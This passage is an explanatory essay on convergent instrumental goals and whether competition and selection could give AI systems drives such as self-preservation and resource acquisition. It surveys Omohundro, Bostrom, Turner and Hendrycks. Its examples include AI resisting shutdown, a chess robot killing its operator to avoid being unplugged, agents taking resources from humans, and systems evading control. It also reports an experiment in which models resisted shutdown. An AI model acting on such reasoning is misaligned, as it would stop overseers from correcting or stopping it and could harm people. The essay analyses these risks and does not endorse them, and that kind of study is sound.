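# Convergent instrumental goals and whether selection alone produces them in artificial systems

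## What convergent instrumental goals are and how they might arise

A convergent instrumental goal is a goal that would help achieve a wide range of other goals. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the term for a few such goals, including staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals. Many of them expect capable AI systems to pursue these more or less regardless of the purpose their makers had in mind. This has become one of the main reasons people worry about advanced AI, since a machine with a harmless purpose could still do a great deal of harm if it resisted shutdown or took resources that people need. Writers agree much less about what would cause a system to behave this way.

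A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps achieve something else. An instrumental goal is convergent if it helps with a wide range of final goals, though not necessarily all of them. For example, a person who wants to sail round the world and a person who wants to open a bakery may have no final goal in common, but both would benefit from having money. Money would not help someone whose final goal is to keep a vow of poverty.

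The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave the earliest well-known list for AI in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argues that advanced systems will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves. They will express their goals as an explicit utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is, and try to act as rational economic agents. They will protect the utility function from modification and their measure of success from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists five goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom adds that for software that can copy itself or move between machines, the survival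 of any particular copy may matter little, and keeping the goal intact becomes the more basic aim.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological tug. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. The word is still useful for discussing causes if we narrow it to mean a standing disposition to pursue one of these means across many situations, whatever produced that disposition.

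### Useful, worth pursuing, actually pursued

Bostrom argues that attaining certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, and infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what agents will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Together, these distinctions separate three claims: that a means would be useful, that a system has reason to pursue it, and that the system is disposed to pursue it.

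Usefulness is the easiest of these to establish, but sometimes only because it is built into a definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, but Gallow remarks that the same is true of birthday candles without drawbacks.

Something can be useful for an agent's goals without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow's ends, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this system to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. An agent's other goals matter too. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad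 also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same point to survival. Even if staying in operation would serve one of a system's goals, this shows little about what the system will do until we know its other goals and how much weight each carries.

"Reason" here is relative to the system's own final goals, however odd they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a madman ought to take the means to a mad end, but predicting behaviour does not require settling that question.

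Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, restate Omohundro's drives as incentives. For example, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it. But Gallow warns that "it will be incentivised" can mean either that success would be valuable or that the attempt would be rational, and that people often prove the first and then rely on the second.

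Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal as something that agents with most final goals have instrumental reason to pursue in any given situation. In the formal version, an agent with a randomly generated utility function chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, where *a* leads to a future that ranks higher on some scale, such as power. The scale is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose *a* than *b*, weakly convergent if it is always at least as likely to choose *a*, and absolutely convergent if it always chooses *a* with probability 1. The agent maximises expected utility, so in this model it is always disposed to do what it has most reason to do.

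An actual system may have a reason to pursue an instrumental goal and fail to notice it, although Bostrom expects such failures to become rarer as intelligence grows. It may also choose its actions in a way that the reason doesn't influence. Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the world determines which plans would work and how much success a safe plan gives up, but which plan a system picks depends on how it generates and compares plans. One reader replied that counting plans can still be a decent first explanation. For example, someone who slides a door shut between two containers of gas won't trap 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles look like that. Turner's point still holds in principle. How much it matters in practice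 is an empirical question that depends on whether real AI systems resemble the person at the door, who has no control over the particles.

The opposite case is a disposition with no reasoning behind it. Bostrom notes that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, without having to work out that being alive is good for their projects. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) makes a related distinction in AI, separating the conditions a system needs to achieve the end its makers gave it from behaviour that only looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal. Such behaviour arises from accidents of training, user input and deployment.

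A drive is a disposition, so it takes more than one episode to show that a system has one. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When a team at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. This is evidence against a disposition that holds across situations, but it is not decisive on Omohundro's definition, because a clear instruction might count as counteracting a drive.

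### Selection

One process that can produce dispositions without any reasoning is selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

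While all three conditions hold, the population will change. The third is slightly stronger than necessary, because it is enough for the trait to be inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction from then on.

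Lewontin's conditions do not require genes. He says cultural inheritance would suffice, as would any other mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents. Scarcity is not required either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Selection can also act on molecules. In experiments that Lewontin describes, Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA multiply in a simple mixture with a copying enzyme. When the mixture contained a substance that slows copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. So selection can spread resistance among things that have no goals, but only where resistance helps them multiply. It favours whatever leaves more copies under current conditions, and Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee that this will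 match Omohundro's list or Bostrom's.

For artificial systems, selection is a change in a population that occurs because variants with some heritable trait last longer or leave more copies than others. Fitness is the rate at which a variant does so relative to its rivals. According to Godfrey-Smith, biologists have no theoretical need to distinguish natural from artificial selection, but the distinction matters for AI because it affects which traits increase fitness. In human-directed selection, people decide which systems to copy, as breeders do with animals, and a system that shuts down on request may have high fitness. In open selection, systems multiply without anyone deciding which ones should.

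Some familiar practices fall short of selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he is inclined to call this culling only part of evolution by natural selection. A company that withdraws its worst-behaved models is culling. If it then builds new models from the remaining ones, and the new models resemble them, Lewontin's conditions hold. Training a single network by adjusting its internal settings is harder to classify, because there is no population of competing networks.

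### Self-organisation and attractors

Order can also appear without competition or reproduction. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls down, swings back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. It returns there after a nudge, though a hard enough knock sends it over the rim. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state that a system settles into from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor may also be a repeating cycle.

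Self-organisation is order that arises from the interactions of a system's parts, with no designer and no selection among rival systems. A standard example is a thin layer of oil over a flame, which forms a regular pattern of rolling cells when it gets hot enough, although no part of the oil contains a plan of the pattern. Like the marble, the oil settles into a stable state, but it does so through many parts acting on one another.

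In Lewontin's account of the origin of life, which reflects the view current in 1970, the first complex molecules on Earth did not serve as templates for further copies. Natural selection could begin only with reproduction and heredity, so any order among these molecules must have had another source. A marble that returns to a stable state after a disturbance "resists" it only figuratively, and whether such a tendency ever amounts to a drive is a separate question.

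### Four candidate causes and two readings of "selection alone"

There are four main candidates for what might give an artificial system these drives.

- Reasoning about means: a system that plans well works out that survival and resources would help, which is the explanation Omohundro and Bostrom give.
- Selection: systems that persist and spread come to outnumber those that do not, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues.
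- Self-organisation: the parts of a system settle into a pattern that maintains itself, an idea that draws on the work of the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman.
- Imitation of human text: a language model learns from the writing of people who fear death and want money, and reproduces what it finds there.

Bostrom's paper contains an earlier version of the last idea. It suggests that a digital mind made directly from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, might inherit the motives of the original, though text is a much looser template than a brain.

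Selection and reasoning can work together to produce convergent instrumental goals. Omohundro (2009) suggests in *AGI-08 Talk* that economic competition and evolution both make agents more rational, but only where rivals already exploit their irrational behaviour. A system that examines its own design could then remove weaknesses that no rival has found yet.

The claim that selection alone produces the drives can therefore mean two things. It can mean that selection is sufficient, so that the drives follow wherever it operates, with no help from reasoning or human text. It can also mean that selection is necessary, so that nothing else can produce them. Either claim could be true without the other. The same terms have been applied to the conditions for selection itself. Lewontin later called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection, in a passage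 that the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes.

Populations that meet Lewontin's conditions but do not develop the drives would be evidence that selection is not sufficient. One failed experiment would be weak evidence, since it may have run too briefly or offered too little variation. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, and a population that lost a drive under continued selection would be stronger still. If all the counterexamples come from human-directed selection, a defender can still claim that open selection is sufficient, so counterexamples from open selection would also be needed. A drive that appears in systems that can plan, or that have learned from human writing, does not show that selection alone was enough.

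A single clear case of a system that has a drive without any selection for it would show that selection isn't necessary. One such case would be a planning program that someone writes once and that reliably disables its own off switch because its search rates plans ending in shutdown lower. A defender of the claim that selection is necessary might answer that evolution produced the programmer and the people who wrote every text a language model learns from. That is true of everything people make, though, and if all of it counts as selection, no evidence could refute the claim. The claim becomes testable if it is limited to selection among the artificial systems themselves. A survival drive that a model picked up from human writing would then count against it, even though the writers' own drive came from evolution.

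## The view that pursuing goals well is enough

The oldest account of the drives holds that a system needs only a goal and enough skill to work out how to achieve it. Its ancestors need not have competed to survive. Bostrom compares an AI with an alien. The alien presumably evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. But the sand-counting AI would often have a reason to protect itself, because it must continue to exist to keep counting.

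### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. He assumes that it takes the actions most likely to achieve this goal. The argument applies whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

The first drive is towards self-improvement. A better search algorithm would help the robot in every later game, while a good move helps in only one, so the robot has a strong reason to improve its own software. It also has a reason to be careful and understand how it works before changing anything, because a mistake that altered its goals would last just as long. Omohundro doubts that its makers could prevent these changes by locking the robot out of its own code. A robot that stood to gain from a change would treat the lock as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second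 program to do the forbidden work.

The robot's makers may have left its goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. If the robot expects its later versions to modify themselves too, it has a reason to state those goals clearly, so that the later versions keep serving them. A robot that cares about both chess and checkers also has to settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and a utility function settles such trade-offs.

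The drive towards rationality arises because inconsistent preferences can waste an agent's resources. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles indefinitely, wasting time and energy. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent is open to losses like this unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expects that a robot able to inspect its own design would remove such weaknesses. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out.

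The robot will also protect its utility function, because it judges every plan by its current goals. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would expect to play less chess, which it currently considers a worse outcome. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) allows for some exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In game-theoretic conflicts, a system might benefit from adding a desire for revenge to its goals and revealing it to deter rivals.

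A related danger is counterfeit success. Suppose the robot records its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, the easiest way is to raise the number directly, without playing chess. But if its goal is to win actual games, it has a reason to keep the register accurate, because a false count would mislead it.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to win games would try to protect itself. The robot predicts that it will win no more games if someone unplugs it, so it ranks that future very low and looks for a plan that avoids it. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the plan may be to kill the roboticist, since nothing in the robot's utility function counts against murder. The robot may also store its data in several places or copy itself. Copies make the loss of any one robot less serious,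 but Omohundro thinks each would still usually try to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Finally, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It does better to acquire these early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. It also has a reason to waste as little as possible, since improving its efficiency takes resources once but saves them for the rest of its working life. To get the most from what it has, it should shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would do as much good in one part as in any other.

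None of these steps in Omohundro's argument requires a rival robot. A person ready to unplug the robot is enough to give it a reason to defend itself.

### A wide range of goals and situations

Omohundro expects the drives in almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom is more guarded and speaks only of many intelligent agents, and of "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He also attaches conditions to each goal on his list. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its final goal extends some way into the future and it could still act on that goal later. More intelligence is also not always worth the resources it takes. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might likewise need little knowledge of its own.

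Bostrom thinks the drive to acquire resources does not depend on competition. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status, but in his view a superintelligence without rivals would still have reason to acquire more than it needed to run. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences, or computers that work out how to use the planet better. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, it could settle much of the reachable universe with one successful launch. Competition can weaken the reason to expand, because a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

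Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but a system that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility. This assumes that the system acts on very small gains in probability, and one that stopped once the probability of success was high enough would have no such use for extra resources.

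### Why an agent would use a region it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to examine whether a machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. The model's universe consists of a finite number of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, each region gets a score based on its final state. The agent's utility is the sum of these scores, and it always follows a plan that maximizes this sum. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there.

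The model also includes what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", in which a series of actions in a region produces new resources without permanently using any up. They compare it to building solar panels, which uses energy at first but eventually generates enough to make up for it.

Their weakest result is that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Another optimal plan might still take nothing, but a further condition rules this out. Let *u* be the best total the agent could achieve in all the other regions without resources from this one. If this region's resources would make a total greater than *u* possible, then every optimal plan takes resources from it. Taking them doesn't change this region's score, because the agent is indifferent to it, and it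 allows a higher total elsewhere, so any plan that takes nothing is worse than one the agent could have followed.

A little concern for the region may not protect it. Suppose the difference between the best and worst possible scores for the region is *d*. Every optimal plan still takes resources from it if doing so allows a total elsewhere greater than *u* + *d*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It aims to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

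For example, suppose the agent starts with no energy. It cares about region A, which contains three 0s, and is indifferent to region B, which also contains three bits. If it leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn one of the 0s in A and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in B for energy, it can turn every 0 in A into a 1, for a score of 3.

Even if the agent cared about B, it would still change it. Every optimal plan in the toy universe leaves at most one 0 in such a region, because the agent burns the others or turns them into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask us to imagine that people live there. Unless the agent's scores happen to match what these people want, the agent will strip or rearrange their region.

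Some writers have objected that a powerful AI would trade with people, or would find more energy in space than on Earth. In the model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would. A richer region elsewhere is no reason to leave a poorer one alone if the agent can use both. The agent would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible given that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

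They acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and that no real system could literally maximise expected utility in a realistic environment. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death only crudely, for example as a state of some region that leaves the agent with no effective actions. The model therefore supports the argument about resources better than the argument about survival.

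### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Shutdown is easier to represent in the framework of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which examines which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have.

Their environments are Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states and a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent may care less about later rewards, so a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards. The optimal value of a state *s* under a reward function *R*, written *V\*(s)*,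 is this expected total for an optimal policy starting from *s*.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average of its optimal value over many reward functions:

power of *s* = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (*V\*(s)* − *R(s)*)

The definition subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move for good to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Having another option raises the average because the agent can take whichever turns out better.

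This average depends on which reward functions go into it. If every reward function rewarded only the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to say that an action is best for "most" goals without first deciding how likely each goal is.

Turner and colleagues show this with a symmetry argument. In a simple case, an agent can go left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left and perhaps something more. Each state on the left then has a counterpart on the right. If a reward function makes it strictly better to go left, swapping the rewards of each state and its counterpart produces a reward function that makes it strictly better to go right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Among all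 the ways of rearranging the same rewards over the states, at least as many therefore favour right as favour left. If the right-hand side also has an option that is worth choosing and has no counterpart on the left, then for some sets of rewards, strictly more arrangements favour right.

An exact copy of this kind is rare in complicated environments. The main theorem requires less, by considering an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward. That average depends only on which states the agent ends up in or keeps returning to, not on what happens on the way. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

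In a small example, an agent can go left from its starting state to a single end state, or right to a fork where it chooses among three others. Once it reaches an end state it stays there, and its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. The rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Any such distribution gives the same result, and ties have probability zero. Going left is optimal only if the left-hand end state has the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

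The same result follows without any random draw. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 4 on the left, and the other eighteen put it somewhere on the right.

If the end state on the left is shutdown, the arithmetic stays the same, so three quarters of these goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. With 99 end states on the right, the figure would be 99 per cent. Shutdown earns a reward like any other state and is sometimes the best choice, so the agent has no built-in aversion to it. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of these goals only because shutdown is a single outcome, while an agent that keeps running can choose among several.

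Turner and colleagues give a larger example based on the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards. If going left would get the player killed by a ghost at once, most reward functions still make it optimal in the long run to go another way, because the player can then end up in many more places. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

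The 3/4 figure is a share of possible goals, not a forecast for any particular machine. Designers don't choose goals at random, and critics dispute how much such theorems imply about the systems people train. Later work has, however, extended the results beyond optimal policies.

### What the agent must be like

These arguments apply only to agents that meet certain conditions. First, the agent must care about the future. In the example with four end states, an agent that cared only about its reward at the next step would compare shutdown with the fork itself and ignore everything beyond it. If the fork's reward came from the same distribution as shutdown's, the chance that going right was optimal would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, and the tendency to avoid shutdown would disappear.

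The agent must also be able to foresee what its actions will lead to. A chess robot that didn't connect the plug with its future games would have the same reason to guard the plug, but wouldn't act on it. The agent must also be able to do something about the threat. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes this point about the human power to override an AI. Clark says the agent has only a regret unless some available action would weaken this power and gain the agent more than it loses, in which case it has an incentive to take that action.

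None of this requires the agent to be conscious or malicious, but Clark assumes that the agent has consistent preferences over all outcomes and regards its goal as settled. An agent that suspected it had the wrong goal might prefer to leave people able to correct it.

People who hold this view expect developers to build agents that meet the conditions, because such agents are useful. According to Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a press release about one of Omohundro's later papers, military and economic pressures create a need for systems that can react quickly and make rational decisions without human input. A company that wants an AI to run a research project needs it to pursue a goal for months, anticipate problems and work around them. An AI that can anticipate and work around a broken instrument or a late delivery may be able to do the same with its own shutdown.

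This involves a kind of selection, since customers and developers decide which systems spread. But they would select systems for getting things done, and a system that openly resisted shutdown would presumably sell badly. If capable systems resisted anyway because they had worked out that staying in operation would serve their goals, their drive to stay in operation would come from planning, even though the market had made such capable planners common.

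## The view that competition selects for the drives

A system might also resist shutdown without having worked out that staying in operation is useful. If some AI systems happen to be harder to remove than others, they will tend to last longer and leave more copies, so later systems will tend to resemble them. Dan Hendrycks develops this idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. The most influential AI systems could then be selfish even if nobody wanted them to be.

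### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks uses "selfish behaviour" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require selfish intent. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would not last long, because lions with it would have fewer cubs of their own.

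Hendrycks then argues that AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because many of them are likely to exist at once and people will want them for different purposes, such as maximizing a company's profit or defending a country. Groups of varied systems also tend to make better decisions than a single system, which gives developers another reason to build more than one.

Later systems will also resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this retention and points out that it doesn't require exact copying. Developers adapt existing models, and AI agents might imitate one another or design their own successors. Even a company that trains a model from scratch reuses network designs, data and training environments that worked before. Similarly, Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft built its newer browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

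The individuals in this population are whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people copy trained models, modify them, use them to train successors, or abandon them. It treats the training of a single network as development, more like the growth of one animal than the evolution of a species.

Finally, some systems will spread faster than others, often for harmless reasons such as greater accuracy. But a system might also spread because it only appears useful, for example by telling people what they want to hear. Hendrycks thinks self-preservation would help too. If a business has one AI that is easy to switch off and another that it has built into its daily operations, it is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive and serve as a model for later systems. Power could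 also help, because a system with more resources is better at achieving its creator's goals and could pressure people to keep using it.

This explanation differs from Omohundro's even where the behaviour is the same. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it foresees the consequences of being unplugged, but the AI in Hendrycks's example may predict nothing and last only because removing it would be inconvenient. Hendrycks does not claim that selection is the only source of such behaviour, and he considers the danger greater if AI systems also intend to act selfishly.

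But Hendrycks's notion of selfishness is much wider than the drives. It often includes an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, it includes an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. An AI could do either without any disposition to protect itself or acquire resources, so selfish systems could spread without the drives spreading too.

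Hendrycks also writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. This is true only if everything else is equal. An annual plant dies after it sets seed, and a program that closes when it finishes its task may still have millions of copies. In Hendrycks's own history of web browsers, Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but people still abandoned it as it fell behind other browsers. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

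### Firms and militaries under pressure

Hendrycks doubts that developers will reliably copy only the systems that behave well, because developers compete with one another. Even if some care about safety, others will be tempted to take shortcuts to gain an advantage. A military could face the same pressure if waiting for a person to approve each step made it slower than its rivals.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems have performed better and become less transparent with each advance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess and other games by playing against itself, but its decisions were harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Hendrycks expects people to give AI more open-ended tasks, such as finding new ways to make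 money, and to know less about how it carries them out.

These examples support the claim that competition can outweigh a preference for systems that people understand. They are weaker evidence about self-preservation, because a system can be hard to understand and still easy to switch off.

Hendrycks's prediction depends more on what happens once AI systems do much of the work of developing new ones. People would then have less influence over each generation, and generations could be far shorter than the decades a human one takes, since an AI system might modify its own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Evolution depends on the number of generations, so large changes could happen quickly. Hendrycks expects the systems with the fewest constraints to improve fastest and to drift furthest from what their designers intended.

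In this argument, humans therefore direct selection at first, but it eventually becomes something close to open selection. Hendrycks accepts that people could prevent this shift by coordinating to limit competition, but says that would take unprecedented global cooperation.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. We can write it as:

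*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, and *w* is its fitness, the number of successors it leaves. *Z* and *W* are the population averages of *z* and *w*, and Δ*Z* is the change in *Z* over one generation. The term *d* is the average trait value of a system's successors minus its own.

Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part of the change that comes from selection. It equals the average of *w* × *z* across all systems, minus *W* × *Z*. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such link.

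The term E(*w* × *d*) is the average of *w* × *d* over the population. It covers changes between a system and its successors, such as copying errors or deliberate modifications. If every successor has the same trait value as its predecessor, *d* is always zero, and so is this term.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of systems resist shutdown. These systems have a trait value of 1 and the others have 0, so *Z* is 0.1. Copies always inherit the trait value of the original. In each round, resistant systems leave an average of 1.1 copies and the others leave 1, so *W* is 1.01. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.11, and subtracting 1.01 × 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.009. Dividing by 1.01 gives a change of about 0.009, so the share of resistant systems rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent.

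This small change accumulates. At first there is one resistant system for every nine others. Each round multiplies this ratio by 1.1, so after 50 rounds there are about 13 resistant systems for every non-resistant one. If resistant systems leave only 0.9 copies, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.9 instead, and they almost disappear.

| Rounds | Resistant share if they leave 1.1 copies | Resistant share if they leave 0.9 copies |
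|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 3.7% |
| 25 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 93% | 0.06% |

In both populations, members vary in the trait, inherit it perfectly and differ in fitness, so both populations meet Lewontin's conditions. The outcome depends on whether resistance increases or decreases copying. Resistance might increase copying if people tried to delete the systems and often failed, or decrease it if customers stopped using any system that refused to shut down. The equation does not determine which of these will happen. Hendrycks is right that it applies to AI, but the prediction of selfishness comes from further assumptions about what helps an AI spread.

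A trait can also spread without being useful, or even if it is unpopular. Suppose customers choose systems only for how capable they are, and the most capable systems also tend to resist shutdown. Resistance then covaries positively with fitness, although no customer wants it and it does not help the systems spread.

Changes between generations can work against selection. Suppose resistant systems still leave 1.1 copies, but developers retrain one in ten of those copies not to resist. The last term of the equation is now 0.1 × 1.1 × (−0.1), or −0.011, which outweighs the covariance of 0.009. The share of resistant systems falls from 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent in the first round and keeps falling.

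### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish cases in which people control copying from cases in which they do not. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

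In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Developers already do this on a small scale when they generate many versions of a prompt, test them and use the best ones to produce more. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and the systems best at spreading there become more common.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely in a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem, they expect selfish behaviour by default wherever multiplication, heredity, variability and selection occur together. They cite digital worlds in which self-copying programs evolved into parasites. They come close to claiming that open selection is sufficient for selfishness, though their notion of selfishness, like Hendrycks's, includes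 more than the drives.

Some proponents of this view also think developers could lose control of the AI systems they breed. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk production, which do not help a cow escape from the farm. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and evading their control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that thousands of years of breeding have made domesticated animals easier to control, while selecting AI for intelligence could have the opposite effect.

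Different people may also select for different things. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues argue that a company might select for docility, while online platforms that use its models select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. This later selection could bring back traits that the company had removed. Boudry objects that this is still breeding by people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

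### Faster than biological evolution

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because it can pass on what it learns. If a model learns a skill and its developers save its updated parameters, every later copy starts with that skill, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms their parent developed at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian.

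Developers can also transfer parts between AI systems by adding an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves, or by merging the parameters of several models. The Brighter Side of News reports that the paper compares such exchanges with horizontal gene transfer, in which one bacterium acquires genes from another that is not its parent. A strain of bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic this way without first developing the right mutation itself.

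Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict which functions would help it replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides them (Open Forum, *The evolution of AI*, 2026). If such a system became common, its success would not show that selection alone had produced its drives, because the model's own planning would have supplied some of the variation.

### Why imperfect control may favour evasion

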